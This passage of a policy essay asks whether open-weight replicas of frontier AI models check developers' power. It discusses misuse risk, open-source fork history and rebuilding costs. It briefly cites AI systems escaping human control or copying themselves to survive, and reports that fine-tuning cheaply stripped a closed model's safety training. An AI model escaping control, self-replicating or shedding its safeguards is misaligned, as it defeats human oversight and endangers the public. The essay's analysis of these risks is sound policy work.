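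Nobody can quietly alter the hospital's model by sending out an update, either. The hospital can check its file against a digital fingerprint taken when it finished testing, which will reveal any change to the weights. It still has to trust Amazon to run that file faithfully. But to slant the answers, a cloud company would have to tamper with a customer's system, which is riskier than changing its own product.

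Slater and Masiello take a position between the two camps. They expect that a few big companies may go on dominating AI, as they dominate web browsers despite the open-source Firefox, but they also think open alternatives help "shape and constrain the power of market players". If they are right, concentration figures alone can't settle the argument. Five companies could own 71% of the chips and still behave well because their customers can leave. Baumol raised the same possibility about markets with little visible competition.

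But although leaving protects a customer from bad treatment, it doesn't make the customer an equal. Even if the hospital and a giant cloud company run identical weights, the company can run thousands of copies for every one the hospital runs. This hardly matters for drafting discharge letters, but it matters a great deal if the worry is that somebody will use AI to dominate research, surveillance or politics, where the number of copies may count for as much as the quality of each.

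### What would decide between the two views

Hosting prices are one test of this view, because many companies can sell access to the same open-weight model. If the price stays close to what the machines cost, and customers leave a host that raises it, then the developer has lost power and the cloud companies haven't gained it. If hosts can charge nearly what the closed model cost, or can tie customers to their other products, then the profit has only moved from the developer to the hosts, as Azoulay and colleagues would predict. Chip shortages could complicate the test, because they can raise prices even when hosts compete hard.

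The best evidence on conduct other than pricing would come from a good replica that competes equally with two developers, one that owns chips, a cloud business and a browser, and one that has little besides its model. If both drop an unpopular restriction when the replica appears, the threat of losing customers is enough to restrain them. If only the developer without the other assets drops it, power comes mostly from the assets around the model.

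## The view that spreading frontier models is too dangerous a check

Some people who fear concentrated power accept that replicas of frontier models might restrain developers, but still don't want outsiders to copy the models widely. Whoever holds a replica also gets any dangerous abilities the model has, and the developer can't refuse that person's requests or close their account. If a model could help someone make a pandemic virus, these people would rather restrain its developer in some other way.

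The argument predates today's frontier models. Krakovna (2016) reported in *Clopen AI* that AI safety researchers already disagreed about openness. Krakovna also thought it was right to fear that only a few people would have the power to build a very capable AI and choose its values.

### Less time to be careful

The Oxford philosopher Bostrom (2017) gave the fullest early treatment of this view in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He asked what would happen if developers published their code, algorithms and scientific ideas as they worked. Everyone would have the same methods, so only computing power and data would separate the leader from the rest. More teams would be close behind the leader, who would have less time to spend on safety.

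In one of Bostrom's examples, a developer can add a vital safety mechanism only after the rest of the system works, and the mechanism takes six months to build and test. A developer with a year's lead can add it and still finish first, but one with a two-month lead has to skip it or lose its lead. The competitors could all agree to wait, but Bostrom expects a large enough group to contain at least one team that won't. He sees the same problem if a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, because only a developer with a comfortable lead can accept the slowdown.

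Replicas can have an effect similar to the one Bostrom described for code and ideas. The sooner they arrive, the less time a careful developer has to pause. If open models are about four months behind, as Mozilla estimates, the leader could lose its place by pausing for six months. But a replica that depends on distilling the leader's newest model would stall during the pause too. Closed developers also already race each other. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were less than a point apart on the command-line test that Moonshot AI reported, so the leader may have little lead for replicas to reduce.

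Bostrom grants that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. He also thinks outside researchers might find safety problems that a developer's staff overlook. But he doubts that many AI systems would keep one another in check, partly because systems built from the same published code could share the same flaw. If the aim is to minimise existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanently ruined future), he tentatively judges that closer competition does more harm than good. He recommends openness about safety methods, goals and plans instead.

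### Keeping weapons out of reach

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, make a more military version of the case. They compare advanced AI to nuclear, chemical and biological technology. They think a technology with both civilian and military uses should spread freely if it mainly helps defenders, but not if it helps attackers cause a catastrophe.

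They put biology in the dangerous category because a virus copies itself while doctors are still looking for a treatment. They make a similar argument about power and water systems, which can run software with known holes for years. A browser such as Chrome is easier to defend because it gets frequent updates. Their example of a likely attacker is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. The cult had limited expertise, and a capable model might supply the expertise such a group lacks.

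Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect companies to keep their model weights from the most capable governments, and think trying to would take years and drive away foreign researchers. They want security good enough to stop terrorists, and an international ban on releasing the weights of models that match expert virologists. They think publishing such weights may be far worse than losing them to a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely to use them than a superpower is.

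They also oppose a monopoly, arguing that an American project to build superintelligence first would provoke China to stop it. They prefer that several responsible states have powerful AI and that each be able to sabotage a rival's bid for domination. They suggest giving each citizen a key to a share of the country's computing power, which only that citizen could switch on or rent out. This would give people some of the leverage workers have from being able to refuse to work.

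Neither proposal does much to help a customer whose supplier overcharges or slants its answers. Sabotage between states also doesn't protect people from their own government if that government takes control of a developer. The keys might protect them, but only while the government honours the keys.

### Counting the holders

The case against wide copying is that the danger grows with the number of holders, which can keep rising because another copy costs almost nothing. A release can't be undone, and many users remove the safeguards. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports thousands of versions on Hugging Face with the safeguards deliberately removed, including hundreds based on OpenAI's open-weight release. Safety therefore depends on the most reckless holder, however careful the others are.

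If each of *n* holders independently has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe over some period, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With an invented *p* of 0.1%, the results are:

| Holders | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.99% |

Each holder in the table has a 99.9% chance of not causing a disaster. That would be impressive for one company, but with a thousand such holders, at least one would probably cause a disaster.

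### Where the arithmetic misleads

The holders' chances probably aren't independent. For example, nobody may know whether a certain model can help make a weapon. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it can, in which case each holder has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a 90% chance that it can't, in which case nobody causes one. Each holder's overall chance is still 0.1%, and the chance of a catastrophe with five holders is still about 0.5%. With a thousand holders, it is now only 10%, because there is a 90% chance that the model can't help any of them. But if the model can help, the outcome is worse, with a thousand holders causing ten catastrophes on average.

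Holders also differ in how likely they are to do harm. A hospital that uses a model to draft letters doesn't want to start a pandemic, and most people who do want to start one lack a laboratory, money or patience. If 990 of the thousand holders each have a one-in-a-million chance of starting one and the other ten each have a 1% chance, the total chance is just under 10%, nearly all of it from the ten. Keeping the model from those ten would help a great deal, but a developer that publishes its weights can't do that.

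Defenders get the model too, as Hugging Face did when it used an open-weight model to analyse the July 2026 attack. If defenders' use of the model halved each holder's chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of a thousand holders causes one would fall from 63% to 39%. To bring it down to 0.5%, the chance with five holders, defenders would have to cut each holder's original chance by a factor of 200. That might be possible for attacks on a browser that updates itself, but it looks very hard for a new biological virus.

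How much release helps defenders depends on who would have got the model anyway. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that restriction delays only people who have no other route to a similar model. A spy agency can steal weights, distil a model or wait for a foreign release, while a small security team often can't. In Commey's illustrative figures, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and defenders take 1.43. After a year, 61% of these attackers would have one, against 50% of defenders. Publishing the model at the start would therefore raise defenders' access by 50 percentage points and these attackers' by 39. But access among amateurs with no other route would rise by nearly the full 100. Release might improve defenders' odds against professionals but also create many new amateur attackers. Commey assumed these rates, and lists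 both the speed of sophisticated attackers and the harm done by newly enabled amateurs among six things that nobody has measured.

The table also leaves out the danger from the few holders themselves. A developer without serious competition might use its models to take over a government. If the chance of that were 20% with five holders and 5% with a thousand, wide copying would remove 15 percentage points of risk. Under the original arithmetic, copying would also add about 63 points to the risk the table does cover, but with only ten dangerous holders it would add less than 10. If the two catastrophes were equally bad, copying would be a serious mistake under the original arithmetic but a good idea with only ten dangerous holders.

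Far fewer than a thousand holders may be enough to restrain developers, though. If each of five developers has an independent 20% chance of abusing its customers, the chance that all five do is only about 0.03%, so customers can nearly always go elsewhere. This is probably the best argument for having a few rivals and no more. But it also assumes that the developers act independently, and a government that can pressure one of its country's developers can usually pressure the others. Customers' ability to switch also doesn't stop a developer that is trying to seize power.

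### A price that might be worth paying

In *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, considers the release of open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He guesses that releasing them would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than keeping them closed behind good safeguards.

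Most of that comes from a small chance of a huge disaster. Greenblatt puts COVID-19's death toll at around 30 million, and thinks such models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%. An increase of exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 expected deaths, so his total implies an increase nearer 0.3%, or deadlier pandemics. He stresses that the figure is very uncertain, because it depends on how many competent bioterrorists there are and whether an early attack would inspire others.

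Even so, Greenblatt thinks the benefits of release probably outweigh the deaths. Open weights let researchers outside the companies study and retrain capable models, and they show the public what AI can do. He hopes both effects would reduce the chance, which he puts at roughly 30%, that AI systems escape human control. He expects AI takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, or about 1.6 billion people. Release would offset one year's 100,000 deaths if it reduced that expected toll by one part in 16,000.

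Almost any small benefit looks worthwhile beside a number that large, so the argument depends on whether release reduces the larger danger at all. Greenblatt admits that release could also speed up AI development. One reader replied that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's large open models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, they might get most of the benefit without anyone releasing a frontier model. Greenblatt also says that the case for release would be much weaker if companies gave outside researchers better access.

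He doesn't campaign for release, which he calls "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. He also expects release to become harmful once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by perhaps 50%, or copy themselves and survive without human help. Open-weight models have improved a lot since June 2025, so those limits may now matter more than his original verdict. Hardly any of his case depends on replicas restraining developers; he mentions only that greater public awareness might help prevent an AI-assisted coup.

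### What restriction does to power

Jeremy Howard responds that keeping models from the public gives too much power to the companies and governments that have them. Konwinski accepts that AI could help people build biological weapons, but calls the instinct to centralise access "one of the least examined assumptions in the AI debate".

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restriction may not even reduce misuse. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, is mainly concerned with countries that can't train their own models. He notes that only 39 countries host large public cloud centres, and only 30 of those have chips suited to AI. Elsewhere, an organisation that can't download a model has to send its data abroad or do without. Gomes expects many to turn to unsupervised tools or to suppliers beyond the reach of Western regulators.

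He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips past American export controls, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using forbidden AI tools. Users can also get dangerous abilities out of closed models. Researchers undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20 by fine-tuning it on ten examples through the company's own service.

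This evidence shows that people can get around restrictions, but not that restrictions fail. Office workers' use of banned chatbots is weak evidence that a terrorist could get hold of a closely guarded virology model. A developer can also withdraw a fine-tuning service when it finds a problem, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Gomes concedes that limits can reduce real risks, especially for extreme capabilities. He proposes building checks into the chips, which would give power to whoever controls those checks. He recognises that a government could use them for surveillance or to shut down inconvenient work, and wants them to require the agreement of several parties.

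### How large the risks are, and which are permanent

Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, complain that the debate pushes people towards one of two bad outcomes, a few dominant labs or powerful open models without enough oversight. Most of the writers here fear both but disagree about which is more likely, and the available numbers are mostly guesses. Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumed values, and keeping the model under the developer's control came out best in 18% of them. That share was about 26% when the assumed losses from control itself, such as political capture, were in the lowest quarter of their range, and about 13% when they were in the highest.

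If developers behaved well merely because outsiders could rebuild their models, the public would avoid much of the danger, because no one else would need to have those models. But public weights are a far more credible threat, so the replicas that best restrain developers are often also the most widely spread.

The two sides also disagree about which mistake could be corrected later. Published weights are permanent, but the danger from them may shrink as defences improve. Greenblatt thinks much better biodefence could eventually remove it, though any pandemic deaths before then could not be undone. A company that dominates a market can lose its position to a competitor, but concentrated power may be permanent if a government uses AI to watch everyone and no longer needs the cooperation of its soldiers and officials. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn of an "unshakable totalitarian regime".

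Waiting is appealing because a developer can publish a closed model later but can't take back an open one. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends selective openness now, partly so that safe openness remains possible when models are more capable. But the developer decides whether to publish later, and one that meant to abuse its power would keep its model closed. Bostrom wrote in 2017 that openness can't be a credible commitment to share the benefits of advanced AI if the developer can reverse it. Weights that a developer could recall would do little for people who needed protection from that developer, though they would be safer for everyone else.

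## Whether forks have restrained the owners of open-source software

Open-source software comes with its source code (the text that programmers write) and a licence that lets anyone change the code and distribute the result. Since the first such licences appeared in the late 1980s, people who dislike what an owner does have been able to fork the software, which means copying the code and developing it independently of the owner. Those who expect replicas to restrain AI developers often point to this history.

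In *Social and Political Infrastructure*, a chapter of his handbook *Producing Open Source Software*, Karl Fogel argues that open-source projects have no true dictators because people can copy a project and leave. He compares this to a ruler whose subjects could copy her whole territory and move to the copy. He thinks she would govern very differently from a ruler whose subjects had to stay. Forks themselves are "very rare", he says, because leaders usually compromise first.

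### Forks that replaced or reformed an owner

GCC is the GNU project's compiler, which turns source code into programs a computer can run. In 1997 Cygnus, a company that sold support for GCC, fell out with the official maintainers and created a fork called EGCS. Fogel recounts in *Forks*, another part of the handbook, that EGCS accepted improvements faster and that some major operating system distributors made it their default compiler. In April 1999, less than two years after the split, the GNU project adopted EGCS's code and put its team in charge. The old maintainers could have kept the GCC name, but users were abandoning their version.

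A dispute over Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, ended similarly. The company Joyent controlled Node.js, and leading contributors thought Joyent released new versions too slowly and gave them too little say. In December 2014 they launched a fork, io.js, relying on their own time and on the companies that employed some of them. Joyent announced plans for an independent foundation two months later, and by September 2015 the two projects had released a joint version.

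In early 2004, the owners of XFree86, the software that drew the windows on most Linux screens, adopted a licence that conflicted with the one covering Linux and much other free software. Computer companies and Linux distributors backed a fork, X.Org, which published its first release within about two months. The owners still kept the new licence, and Foster (2024) records in *The New Dynamics of Open Source* that XFree86 was eventually abandoned.

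Oracle acquired the office software OpenOffice when it bought Sun Microsystems in 2010. That September, long-term contributors who were worried about how Oracle would run the project set up the Document Foundation and launched a fork called LibreOffice, with support from Google, Red Hat and Novell. Seven months later Oracle stopped selling its own version, and it then gave the code to a non-profit foundation. Oracle never agreed to the contributors' demands, but it lost control of the project.

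Two of these four owners reformed and two lost their users. In all four cases, the people who forked the software included some who knew the code well. Linux distributors also did a lot to make three of the forks succeed, because they choose which compiler, display software and office suite their users get by default. When a distributor replaces OpenOffice with LibreOffice, its users switch together without having to organise. The companies that choose people's default AI assistants are seldom as neutral as Linux distributors.

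### Forks after licence changes

The more recent disputes began when cloud companies started selling hosted versions of open-source programs that smaller companies had written. Several of the smaller companies responded by switching to licences that restrict such sales. They couldn't withdraw the versions they had already released, so outsiders could fork the last open version.

Foster's research gives the dates and contributors for three of these forks. They are forks of Elasticsearch, which searches large collections of text and other data; Redis, which stores data that programs need to fetch quickly; and Terraform, which sets up cloud servers.

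| | Elasticsearch and OpenSearch | Redis and Valkey | Terraform and OpenTofu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner changed the licence | February 2021 | March 2024 | August 2023 |
| Time until the fork launched | 68 days | 8 days | 26 days |
| Main backers of the fork | Amazon | Amazon, Google, Oracle and others | Spacelift, Env0, Scalr and others |
| Contributors who had worked on the original | 9 people | 18 of the 29 main contributors in the first six months | None of the 31 main contributors in the first year |
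| Owner restored an open licence | August 2024 | May 2025 | No |

Two of the three owners returned to an open licence. Both say they wanted the fork, so their return may be weaker evidence that forks restrain owners than it first appears.

Elastic, which owns Elasticsearch, had complained that Amazon's cloud arm was confusing customers by selling a service under the Elasticsearch name. Elastic's founder, Shay Banon, wrote in 2024 that he had changed the licence knowing that a fork would follow, and that "while it was painful, it worked". Amazon now had a separate product under a different name, so Elastic felt safe enough to reopen the code. Banon denied that the original change had been a mistake.

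Redis's chief executive gave a similar account in *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license* (Trollope, 2025). He wrote that the licence change "achieved our goal", because Amazon and Google now maintained their own fork, but that it also damaged relations with the Redis community. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis and writes as antirez, felt that the community had never accepted the restrictive licence. He said colleagues had been arguing for an open one since before he rejoined the company.

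Executives have an obvious reason to describe a retreat as a successful plan. Redis was certainly under pressure. In the year before the change, 12 outsiders made 54% of the commits (recorded changes to the code), and in the six months afterwards Foster found no outsider who made five or more. Linuxiac's *Welcome Back to the Open-Source Family, Redis* (2025) points out that Linux distributions also replaced Redis with Valkey, so Redis lost the free exposure of being a default.

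Elastic and HashiCorp, the owner of Terraform, had much less outside help to lose, because their own staff already wrote nearly all the code. Elastic took more than three and a half years to make its software open source again, compared with 13 months for Redis, and HashiCorp never did. Perhaps owners reverse their decision sooner when a fork takes their unpaid programmers as well as their customers, though three cases are too few to establish that.

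Neither Elastic nor Redis returned to its original licence, which let a cloud company sell a modified version and keep its changes secret. Both added the AGPL, an open-source licence that requires anyone who offers a modified version over a network to publish the changes.

More than 100 companies supported a manifesto asking HashiCorp to reverse its licence change, and OpenTofu, a fork of Terraform, had a stable release by January 2024. Futuriom's *Fidelity Ditches Terraform for OpenTofu* (2025) reports that the financial company Fidelity moved to the fork on a very large scale. IBM still agreed to buy HashiCorp about eight months after the licence change, for $6.4 billion according to Voss. *Terraform advances infrastructure lifecycle management for the agentic era* (Chen, 2026) describes features that IBM was still adding to Terraform in October 2026.

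Most Terraform users had little reason to leave. Spacelift's *Terraform License Change (BUSL/BSL)* explains that the licence restricts only companies that offer Terraform to others in competition with IBM's paid products. Spacelift is OpenTofu's largest contributor and would benefit if users were more worried, so its reassurance is fairly convincing.

### Steem and the users who left a buyer behind

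Steem is a blockchain, a ledger kept jointly by many computers, that runs a social network and pays people in tokens for popular posts. Token holders elect 20 "witnesses", who do most of the work of running the ledger. In February 2020 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun bought Steemit, the company that had founded the network and still held about a fifth of the tokens. Steemit had promised not to vote with them. The witnesses didn't trust Sun to keep that promise, so they froze Steemit's tokens. On 2 March, three cryptocurrency exchanges used their customers' tokens to help Sun vote the witnesses out.

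Users launched a fork called Hive 18 days later. They copied the ledger as well as the software, so people kept their posts and balances, but left out the tokens Sun had bought. Volunteers did much of the work, and newly issued Hive tokens paid for running the network afterwards. Sun kept Steem and made no concessions. In May, Steem's new witnesses confiscated tokens worth about $5 million, including some that belonged to leading supporters of Hive.

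The fork helped the users who moved to it but did not reform the owner. Conditions were also unusually favorable, because a blockchain keeps its users' accounts and money in a public record that anyone can copy. Someone who forks a language model gets none of the developer's user accounts, chat histories or revenue.

### Android and the parts that can't be forked

Google publishes the core code of Android, its phone operating system, and others have forked it, including Amazon for its Fire tablets. But manufacturers need Google's permission to include its app store, its maps or the background services that many apps use for notifications and location, all of which are closed source.

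In May 2019, American export restrictions stopped Google from supplying its app store and other services for Huawei's new phones. Huawei could still use Android's open-source code, but the code was a good substitute only where users didn't need Google's services. Huawei's sales in China rose that year because people there already used other app stores. Its sales abroad fell steeply, although later restrictions on chips contributed to that.

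Google also used its closed apps to discourage forks. A manufacturer that wanted the app store on any of its phones had to promise not to sell devices running versions of Android that Google hadn't approved. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, partly for this condition.

A fork is at a disadvantage even when it has all the code. Nyman and Lindman (2013) argue in *Code Forking, Governance, and Sustainability in Open Source Software* that the right to fork makes lock-in and planned obsolescence "all but impossible", but they concede that the original owner keeps the trademark, the reputation and the existing users. In a survey published by the Linux Foundation in November 2026, companies that sell open-source software ranked brand and trust above code as their main competitive advantage.

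### How often forks happen and survive

Famous forks are a poor guide to how forks usually turn out. *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks* (Robles and González-Barahona, 2012) looked for every fork mentioned in the English Wikipedia and found 220. Only 13 dated from before 1998, and about 20 a year had appeared since 2003, although the number of open-source projects was growing much faster.

They could classify the outcomes of 218 forks:

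- In 95 cases, both the fork and the original survived.
- In 65, only the fork survived. But 44 of these forks had taken over software that its owner was abandoning or might abandon, which leaves 21 that outlived an original for some other reason.
- In 30, only the original survived.
- In 19, both died.
- Seven forks merged with the original, and two had other outcomes.

About one fork in ten therefore outlived an original project whose owner wasn't already giving it up. Many of the forks had nothing to do with an owner's misconduct, as the most common reason for starting one was a technical disagreement. The sample also over-represents successful forks, because a fork that nobody used is unlikely to appear in Wikipedia. Fogel judges that "most forks do not succeed".

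*How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?* (Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2020) used a much larger sample from GitHub, the main site for sharing code. GitHub calls any copy of a project a fork, and most copies are made to suggest a small change or are never touched again. The researchers wrote a program to pick out the copies that had become separate projects, and it found 15,306 among 47 million, about one in 3,000.

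About 48% of these separate projects outlived an original that was active when they began, and 41% did not. Both versions stayed alive in only 5% of cases. The remaining 7% or so were attempts to revive dead projects. These survival rates look better than Fogel's remark would suggest. But projects qualified with as few as three users' "stars", and small projects often die because one programmer loses interest, so a fork can outlive the original without having drawn anyone away from it.

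Zhou and colleagues also interviewed 18 maintainers of forks and originals. More than half described forks that began as attempts to improve the original and became separate only after its maintainers rejected the changes or didn't reply. The original projects' maintainers may not have known they risked a fork, so they had no reason to behave differently.

Foster counted about 18 projects that companies had moved to restrictive licences since 2018, and found five lasting forks, all of which followed decisions by just three companies. Foster (2026) notes in *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability* that MongoDB, whose 2018 change began the trend, never faced a lasting fork. A company that moved to a restrictive licence therefore had a good chance of avoiding one.

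### Why the record is hard to interpret

When the threat of a fork deters an owner, there is no fork to count, as with Baumol's markets that nobody enters. Suppose 100 owners could profit from closing their code, and fear of a fork stops 80 of them. The other 20 go ahead, and five of them face forks. Someone who studied only those 20 would conclude that owners can usually close their code without facing a fork, and would miss the 80 who never tried. But the record would look the same if those 80 had never wanted to close their code.

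There is some direct evidence that threats work. *Forking Protocol*, a guide for people considering a fork, describes disputes that went no further than the second step of its process, two steps before the fork itself. But these accounts come from people who believe in the method, and nobody knows how many threats owners ignored. Many owners also leave their licences unchanged because they cannot legally change them alone. Foster explains that a company can do so only under certain conditions, such as when contributors have signed over the rights to their code.

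The other difficulty is that the forks had wealthy corporate backers. Amazon's employees wrote 80% of the code added to OpenSearch in its first year. Valkey's contributors worked for Amazon, Google, Huawei, Ericsson and other large companies, and OpenTofu's main backers sell services that compete with HashiCorp's. The owners aimed the new licences at companies like these, which had a business reason to fork the software and the programmers to do it. Their forks are good evidence that a rich rival can defend itself, but weaker evidence that ordinary users could have.

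Ordinary users still benefited, because anyone can use Valkey or OpenSearch. But that depended on how the rivals responded. After MongoDB changed its licence, Amazon launched a closed service that imitated MongoDB's interface. This helped Amazon's customers but gave nobody else any code to use. And if an owner mistreats its users without costing any large company money, there may be nobody to pay for a fork.

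### Forking code and forking weights

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has compared the company's Llama models to Linux. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, reply that releasing weights without training data doesn't allow a fork in the programmer's sense. The difference would show if the owners of a database program and an open-weight model both announced that future versions would be closed, and a separate group then forked each one.

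Programmers who fork open-source software and people who fork a model from its released weights both start with a working copy that the owner can't take away. The programmers can also rebuild their product from its source code, usually within hours and on ordinary computers. The second group has only the finished weights and couldn't reproduce them.

A month later, each group finds a fault. The programmers can look for the lines responsible, change them, and run tests to see whether anything else has broken. OpenTofu's team did this kind of work even though none of its main contributors had worked on Terraform, because so much of what they needed to know was in the code. Nobody can read a model's weights the way programmers read code. The second group can tune the model on better examples, but without the training data it can't trace the fault to its source.

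Both groups then receive offers of help. Programmers routinely combine improvements from hundreds of strangers, each of whom can see what the others changed. Nobel and colleagues go a little too far in thinking this is impossible with weights alone, since the K2 Team merged five specialist models into one, but it had trained all five itself from the same base.

After a year, each group needs a much better version. The programmers have been building theirs one change at a time. The other group can keep tuning its model, but a larger model or one with a different design generally requires a new training run, and the group has neither the data nor the recipe for that. For example, Nobel and colleagues say that even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have turned Llama 2's weights into Llama 3, because Meta had not released the training data.

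People who fork open-source software have everything they need to make the next version except programmers' time, while people who fork a model's weights have a finished product but no means of producing its successor. A fully open model is closer to ordinary software, but a group forking it would still have to pay for training.

The comparison is too pessimistic about weights in two respects. First, the weights help somewhat in making a successor, because a group can distil the model it holds into a new one. Second, models are easier to replace than databases. If someone else publishes a better model, the group can drop its old fork and tune the new model on the examples it has already collected, whereas a company that changes its database may have to rewrite the programs that depend on it.

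Some AI developers have already changed their licences. According to Lambert, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a fully permissive licence, but the licence for GLM-5.3, which followed in August 2026, requires the largest companies to pass a security review. Google, by contrast, had reserved the right to restrict use of its early Gemma models remotely, but released Gemma 4 under a standard open-source licence.

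A company that objects to Z.ai's new terms can keep using GLM-5.2 indefinitely, just as Amazon kept the last open version of Elasticsearch. Amazon's programmers could develop that version into their own product, but the company using GLM-5.2 would probably have to wait for another developer's next model.

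## What it costs outsiders to rebuild a frontier model

A company that doesn't want to wait for another developer's next model has to train its own. People usually quote the cost of the final training run, which produces the released model. But the company also has to pay for experiments, failed runs, data, staff, and the machines that run the finished model for users.

### The parts of the bill

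Poleg's *The price of the frontier* reports that the most expensive final training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. These runs are still a small part of what the leading developers spend. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only 9.6% of it on final runs. The rest went to running experiments at various scales, generating training data, and training models that OpenAI never released.

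The accounts that two much smaller Chinese companies published before listing on the stock market show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu estimate the share of final runs over a year at 22.6% for MiniMax (about $32 million) and 12.3% for Z.ai (about $27 million). Their margins of error are wide, and about 40% of MiniMax's figure comes from one video model.

Data and staff are also expensive. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on data in the billions of dollars. The data includes simulated tasks that models practise on during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

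Epoch AI has also broken down the spending of three developers. Its figures for Anthropic come from press reports, so they are less certain than its figures for the other two, which come from the companies' published accounts.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for research and development | $4.1 billion | $142 million | $183 million |
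| Computing to serve users | $2.7 billion | $38 million | $9 million |
| Staff | $2.9 billion, including other costs | $48 million | $72 million |
| Other costs | Included with staff | $86 million | $48 million |
| Total | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

If final runs took the shares of research computing that Denain and Wu estimate, they made up roughly 10% of MiniMax's total spending and 7% of Z.ai's. Someone who budgeted only for the final run would therefore have a tenth or less of the money needed.

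### Where the $5.6 million for DeepSeek V3 comes from

DeepSeek published its V3 model in December 2024 with an estimated training cost of $5.58 million. Live in the Future reports that training took 2.79 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, or about eight weeks. That works out to $2 per chip-hour, so the estimate is what it would cost to rent the chips for that time. It excludes salaries, data and serving users.

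Comparisons with American companies often mix up the two kinds of cost. SiliconANGLE (2025), for example, compared the $5.6 million with the hundreds of millions or billions that OpenAI and Anthropic spend to "develop and train" their models. A fairer comparison is with the training of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released six months before V3. Amodei said that it cost "a few $10M's to train", which Epoch AI records in its database of large models. That would make V3 perhaps five times cheaper to train, an impressive saving but far less than a hundredfold.

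If DeepSeek's spending followed the same pattern as MiniMax's or Z.ai's, the full cost of V3 was between $55 million and $80 million, though this is only a guess because companies differ. DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion from outside investors in June 2026, so it evidently needed far more than $5.6 million to keep up.

### Earlier rebuilds

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 and withheld the largest version for fear of misuse. Six months later, two recent Brown University graduates published their own version, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

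Outsiders took longer to rebuild GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020. Lambert dates Meta's OPT to May 2022 and BLOOM, the work of a large international group of volunteers and researchers, to July 2022. Both models had about as many weights as GPT-3. Meta trained OPT for about two months on roughly a thousand chips, which would cost a few million dollars to rent. The BLOOM group received a grant of computing time on a French public supercomputer, worth about €3 million.

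Many companies could have afforded a few million dollars in 2020, so price alone doesn't explain the two-year delay in rebuilding GPT-3. In a forum discussion of why GPT-3 spread more slowly than GPT-2, Cottier pointed to the combination of costly training and unreleased weights. Few people then had both a large computing cluster and experience running one, and many who did may not yet have thought GPT-3 worth copying.

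Many more groups were ready to rebuild a frontier model by September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later, DeepSeek published R1, which did similar work. DeepSeek built R1 on its existing model V3, so it had already done most of the training. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much computing as o1, though it calls its figure for o1 speculative. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

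So the delay fell from two years to four months, although the models had become harder to build. The reason seems to be that more companies already had a good base model, a cluster and an experienced team when the leader showed that something new was possible. A developer that misbehaved today would have to worry much more about those companies than about two graduates with cloud credits.

### What fully open projects can repeat

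Three of the best-known fully open projects are the Allen Institute's Olmo 3, the Swiss public model Apertus, and Marin, a community project. Marin publishes its experiments as it runs them, including the ones that fail. These records may be its most useful contribution to other rebuilders, since experiments account for most of what a developer spends on computing.

By a common rule of thumb, pre-training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. Olmo 3's largest model has 32 billion weights and was trained on about 6 trillion tokens, so it needed roughly 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Marin's largest 2025 model is about the same size and used a similar amount of text. Apertus, with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, needed about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

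Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 80 times as many as Apertus and more than 400 times as many as Olmo 3. If chips rent for $2 an hour and run at 35% of their top speed, which is at the favourable end of Denain and Wu's assumptions, that many operations would cost roughly $800 million. Repeating Apertus's pre-training would cost about $10 million, and Olmo 3's about $2 million.

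Good training recipes make up for some of the difference. Epoch AI notes that Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests while training on a sixth as many tokens, partly thanks to distillation. But Olmo 3 and the models it was compared with are all small. K2-Horizon, a larger fully open model, is much nearer the frontier but still well behind the best closed models at using software tools.

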